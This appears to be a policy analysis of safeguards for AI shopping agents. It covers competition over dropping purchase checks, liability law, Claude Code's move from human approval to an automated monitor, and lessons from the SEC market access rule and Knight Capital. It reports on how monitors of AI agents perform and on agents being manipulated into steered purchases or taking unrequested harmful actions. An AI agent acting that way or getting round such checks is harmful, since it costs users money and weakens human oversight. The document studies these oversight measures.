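The EU's AI Act adds few duties for shopping agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The paper also argues that the Act divides responsibility among the model's developer, the agent's provider and the firm that uses the agent, although each may know little about what the others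 have done. New EU product liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they exclude purely financial losses, so a buyer could rarely use them to recover money lost on a bad purchase.

### Two platforms that could drop their checks

Even a company that prefers to check purchases may stop checking them if its rivals stop. Suppose two platforms offer shopping agents, and each decides whether to check purchases before paying. If both check, each earns 10. If only one drops its checks, customers move to that faster service, which earns 12 while the other earns 6. If both drop their checks, neither gains customers and fraud makes people shop less, so each earns 7.

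| | B checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 12 |
| A drops its checks | A earns 12, B earns 6 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 12 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its checks, A earns 7 by doing the same and 6 by keeping them. A therefore earns more by dropping its checks whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop their checks and earn 7 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept them.

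Now suppose that a platform without checks has to pay an average of 4 for the losses it causes. Dropping checks then earns 8 instead of 12 when the other platform checks, and 3 instead of 7 when it does not. Checking is now better in both cases. A smaller liability can have an odd result:

| Average liability | Earned by dropping if the other checks (10 by checking) | Earned by dropping if the other drops (6 by checking) | Outcome |
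|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 | Both drop |
| 1.6 | 10.4 | 5.4 | One drops and one checks |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | Both check |

When liability is above 2, both platforms do better by checking. Between 1 and 2, one platform checks and the other doesn't, and the one that doesn't check earns more.

The platforms might also keep checking even without liability if they expect to compete for a long time. A platform that drops its checks gains 2 now but loses 3 in every later period if its rival responds by dropping them too. Dropping the checks is worthwhile only if the platform values the next period's profit at less than 40% of this period's. But this works only if each platform notices what the other does, and it probably fails when a new company can enter with no checks and take customers quickly.

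The game also assumes that the checks are worth having. If both platforms would earn 11 without checks, each would still drop them whatever the other did, and both would be better off. In the running example, reviewing a $200 purchase loses about $1.82, so a platform would improve its service by no longer reviewing every one. The fact that companies are dropping their checks is therefore not enough to distinguish a harmful race from a sensible correction.

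### When competition finds the right threshold

Competition can produce the right threshold if the platform bears both the losses and the costs of review. A platform that promises to refund every manipulated purchase will want checks that save more in refunds than they cost. If reviews waste customers' time or make them miss bargains, customers can see this and switch platforms, which should stop the platform from asking for review too often.

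American Express, for example, competes by extending its safeguards to transactions carried out by AI agents. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes this coverage, called Agent Purchase Protection.

The other possibility is that users bear the losses but can see them and value protection. The value of protection is hard to see, however, because users easily notice delays and missed bargains but not the frauds that review prevented. In the running example, reviewing a $5,000 purchase prevents an average loss of $24. It costs $2 of the reviewer's time and $19.60 in lost bargains, for a net gain of $2.40. Someone who noticed only the costs would think the platform without checks was $21.60 better per purchase, when it is $2.40 worse.

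To choose correctly, users would have to notice at least 90% of the losses that review prevents. If the manipulation rate were 3%, noticing 29% would be enough, because there would be more losses to prevent. So competition should work best when fraud is common and obvious, and worst against steering, which users rarely notice. Anthropic's employees, for example, could not tell when a weaker agent had cost them money.

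The platform may also profit when users overlook a steered purchase. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet transactions at launch, but warns that fees, paid placement or advertising could give an agent's platform an interest that its users cannot see. If merchants pay a commission on every sale, the platform earns it on steered purchases too, so a check that stops them reduces its income. Wagman therefore wants enforceable duties of loyalty, like those of financial advisers.

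### How automated checks became the default in Claude

Agent software has already moved away from human approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that the same approach would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic initially left the choice to administrators on its Enterprise plan and promised to email them before changing the default.

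Many users had stopped approving actions one at a time well before the change. By June, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Nearly half of command-line users already had rules that let almost any command through, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

Competition may be eroding human review, because interruptions slow people down and make a product less attractive. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). OpenAI's Codex has a similar automated reviewer, so a company that kept asking for approval could lose customers to one that did not. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the extra computing that the check uses, so cost no longer gives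 them a reason to avoid it.

The change can also be read as replacing a weak check with a better one, since the automated check caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and people caught 13.6%. Many users had no effective check before the change. Permission checks were switched off in a quarter of interactive sessions, so if people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, they would catch only about 10% overall. The new default also suspends users' broadest permission rules while it is on, so some people who had approved everything in advance now have more protection.

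Weaker evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

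Replacement seems to explain the change in Claude Code better than erosion does, because the human check was so weak. Competition may still have affected its timing, and could affect what happens next. If rivals started loosening their automated checks to reduce false alarms, or hiding how often those checks fail, erosion would become the more convincing explanation. Either could also explain the fall in merchants' manual screening of orders.

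Neither reading applies easily to shopping. If OpenAI stops requiring approval for every ChatGPT Wallet purchase, outsiders won't know whether the replacement check catches more forged shops than customers did unless OpenAI publishes a comparison like Anthropic's. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Brokers who sold access without checks

Stock markets had a similar problem with speed. Only registered brokers can generally send orders straight to a US exchange, so other traders have to go through one. In the 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's identification that bypassed the broker's systems. This unfiltered, or "naked", access saved a fraction of a second, which mattered to customers who made money by being first, but no broker checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The research firm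 Aite Group estimated in 2009 that such orders made up 38% of US stock trading.

A broker that kept its checks was slower than one that did not, much like the careful platform in the game. The broker was responsible for its customer's trades, but a mistake large enough to bankrupt it would spread losses to the firms it traded with. In its 2010 release on the subject, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, the program could place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

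In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have automated controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker, not the customer, must generally control these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Because the rule applies to every broker with market access, a broker can no longer win customers by offering access without these checks. The limits resemble the spending caps in an agent's mandate more than human review, since the rule does not require a person to approve orders, which would have been impossible at the speed of automated trading.

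### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule did not prevent one of the most expensive software failures in trading history. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital began using new code to send customers' orders to the market. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied the code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A 2005 change had disconnected the code that would have stopped this function when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

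The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

Knight had several checks, but none stopped the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk depended on people watching a screen.

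By the end, Knight had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. A working $2 million limit could have stopped the server almost immediately, faster than a person could have reacted even to a perfect alert.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, in the agency's first case under the market access rule. Knight bore its own trading loss, so the failure can't be explained by a firm passing its risks to others. Liability gives a company a reason to build good checks, but the company can still fail to notice that one server in eight is running old code. For shopping agents, the equivalent precaution is to enforce the cap at the last point before money leaves, and to regularly test that purchases above the cap are blocked.

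### Comparing the remedies

Liability is probably the best starting point, because it lets companies choose how to prevent losses. Wagman suggests assigning it to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip liable for certain counterfeit fraud.

In the running example, the agent's provider can probably prevent manipulation at the lowest cost. Unchecked manipulation costs an average of $16 on a $2,000 purchase. Review by the principal prevents $9.60 of that but costs $9.84, including lost deals. An automated check that matched the figures from coding, catching 89% of manipulation and blocking 0.4% of good purchases, would prevent $14.24 and lose only about 79 cents of gains. But if the principal bears the loss, the provider gains nothing directly from building such a check. PNC's chief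 executive, Bill Demchak, makes the same case for charging AI developers, according to The Korea Daily, though his own bank would benefit.

Liability has less effect when it is hard to prove. In the competition game, a liability of 4 that courts enforce 40% of the time averages 1.6, and one of the two platforms drops its checks. At that rate, the liability would have to exceed 5 to keep both platforms checking. A small provider may also be unable to pay. If it has $1 million and causes $10 million of losses, it bears at most a tenth of them and will set its threshold with only that share in mind. Principals who bear a modest share of each loss have a reason to write clear instructions, but as the $50 limit showed, this will not make them careful reviewers.

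Minimum checks do not depend on proving who caused a loss, and they can protect against failures too large for the company to pay for. They suit limits that software can enforce exactly, such as a cap on total spending before a person reviews it. Requiring a person to approve purchases above a certain amount would be riskier. If reviewers caught only 15% of hidden manipulation, the rule would impose delays on everyone, provide little protection, and give companies less reason to develop something better. A more sensible rule would require a tested catch rate and let each company decide how to reach it.

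Published loss rates help users choose a platform, and they cost little to produce if platforms already keep records. The UK's payments regulator has published figures on how much each large bank's customers lost to transfer scams and how much they got back. For agents, counting complaints would miss steering that users don't notice and reward platforms that make complaining difficult, so an outside auditor should check a random sample of purchases. The auditor would need to check about 2,300 purchases accurately on each platform to distinguish a 1% manipulation rate from a 2% rate, which is easy for a large wallet provider but hard for a new one. Even accurate rates could mislead if one platform's customers buy riskier things, so the auditor should compare similar purchases.

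Insurance can make hidden differences in platforms' safety visible in their premiums. For the $2,000 purchase, an insurer would expect to pay $16 without checks and $1.76 with the 89% check. If it can verify the check, it can offer the safer platform a premium about $14 lower, which gives the platform a reason to check even before anyone sues. If it can't, both platforms pay the same premium, which benefits the careless one. Insurance also works poorly while liability is unsettled because, as Wagman argues, insurers can price a risk only once the law assigns it.

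Insurers also need protection against a single manipulation that deceives every copy of an agent. The losses from one day could use up years of premiums, and insuring several platforms may not spread the risk if they rely on the same underlying model. An insurer could limit its exposure by capping the total that all its customers' agents may pay any new seller until someone has investigated that seller.
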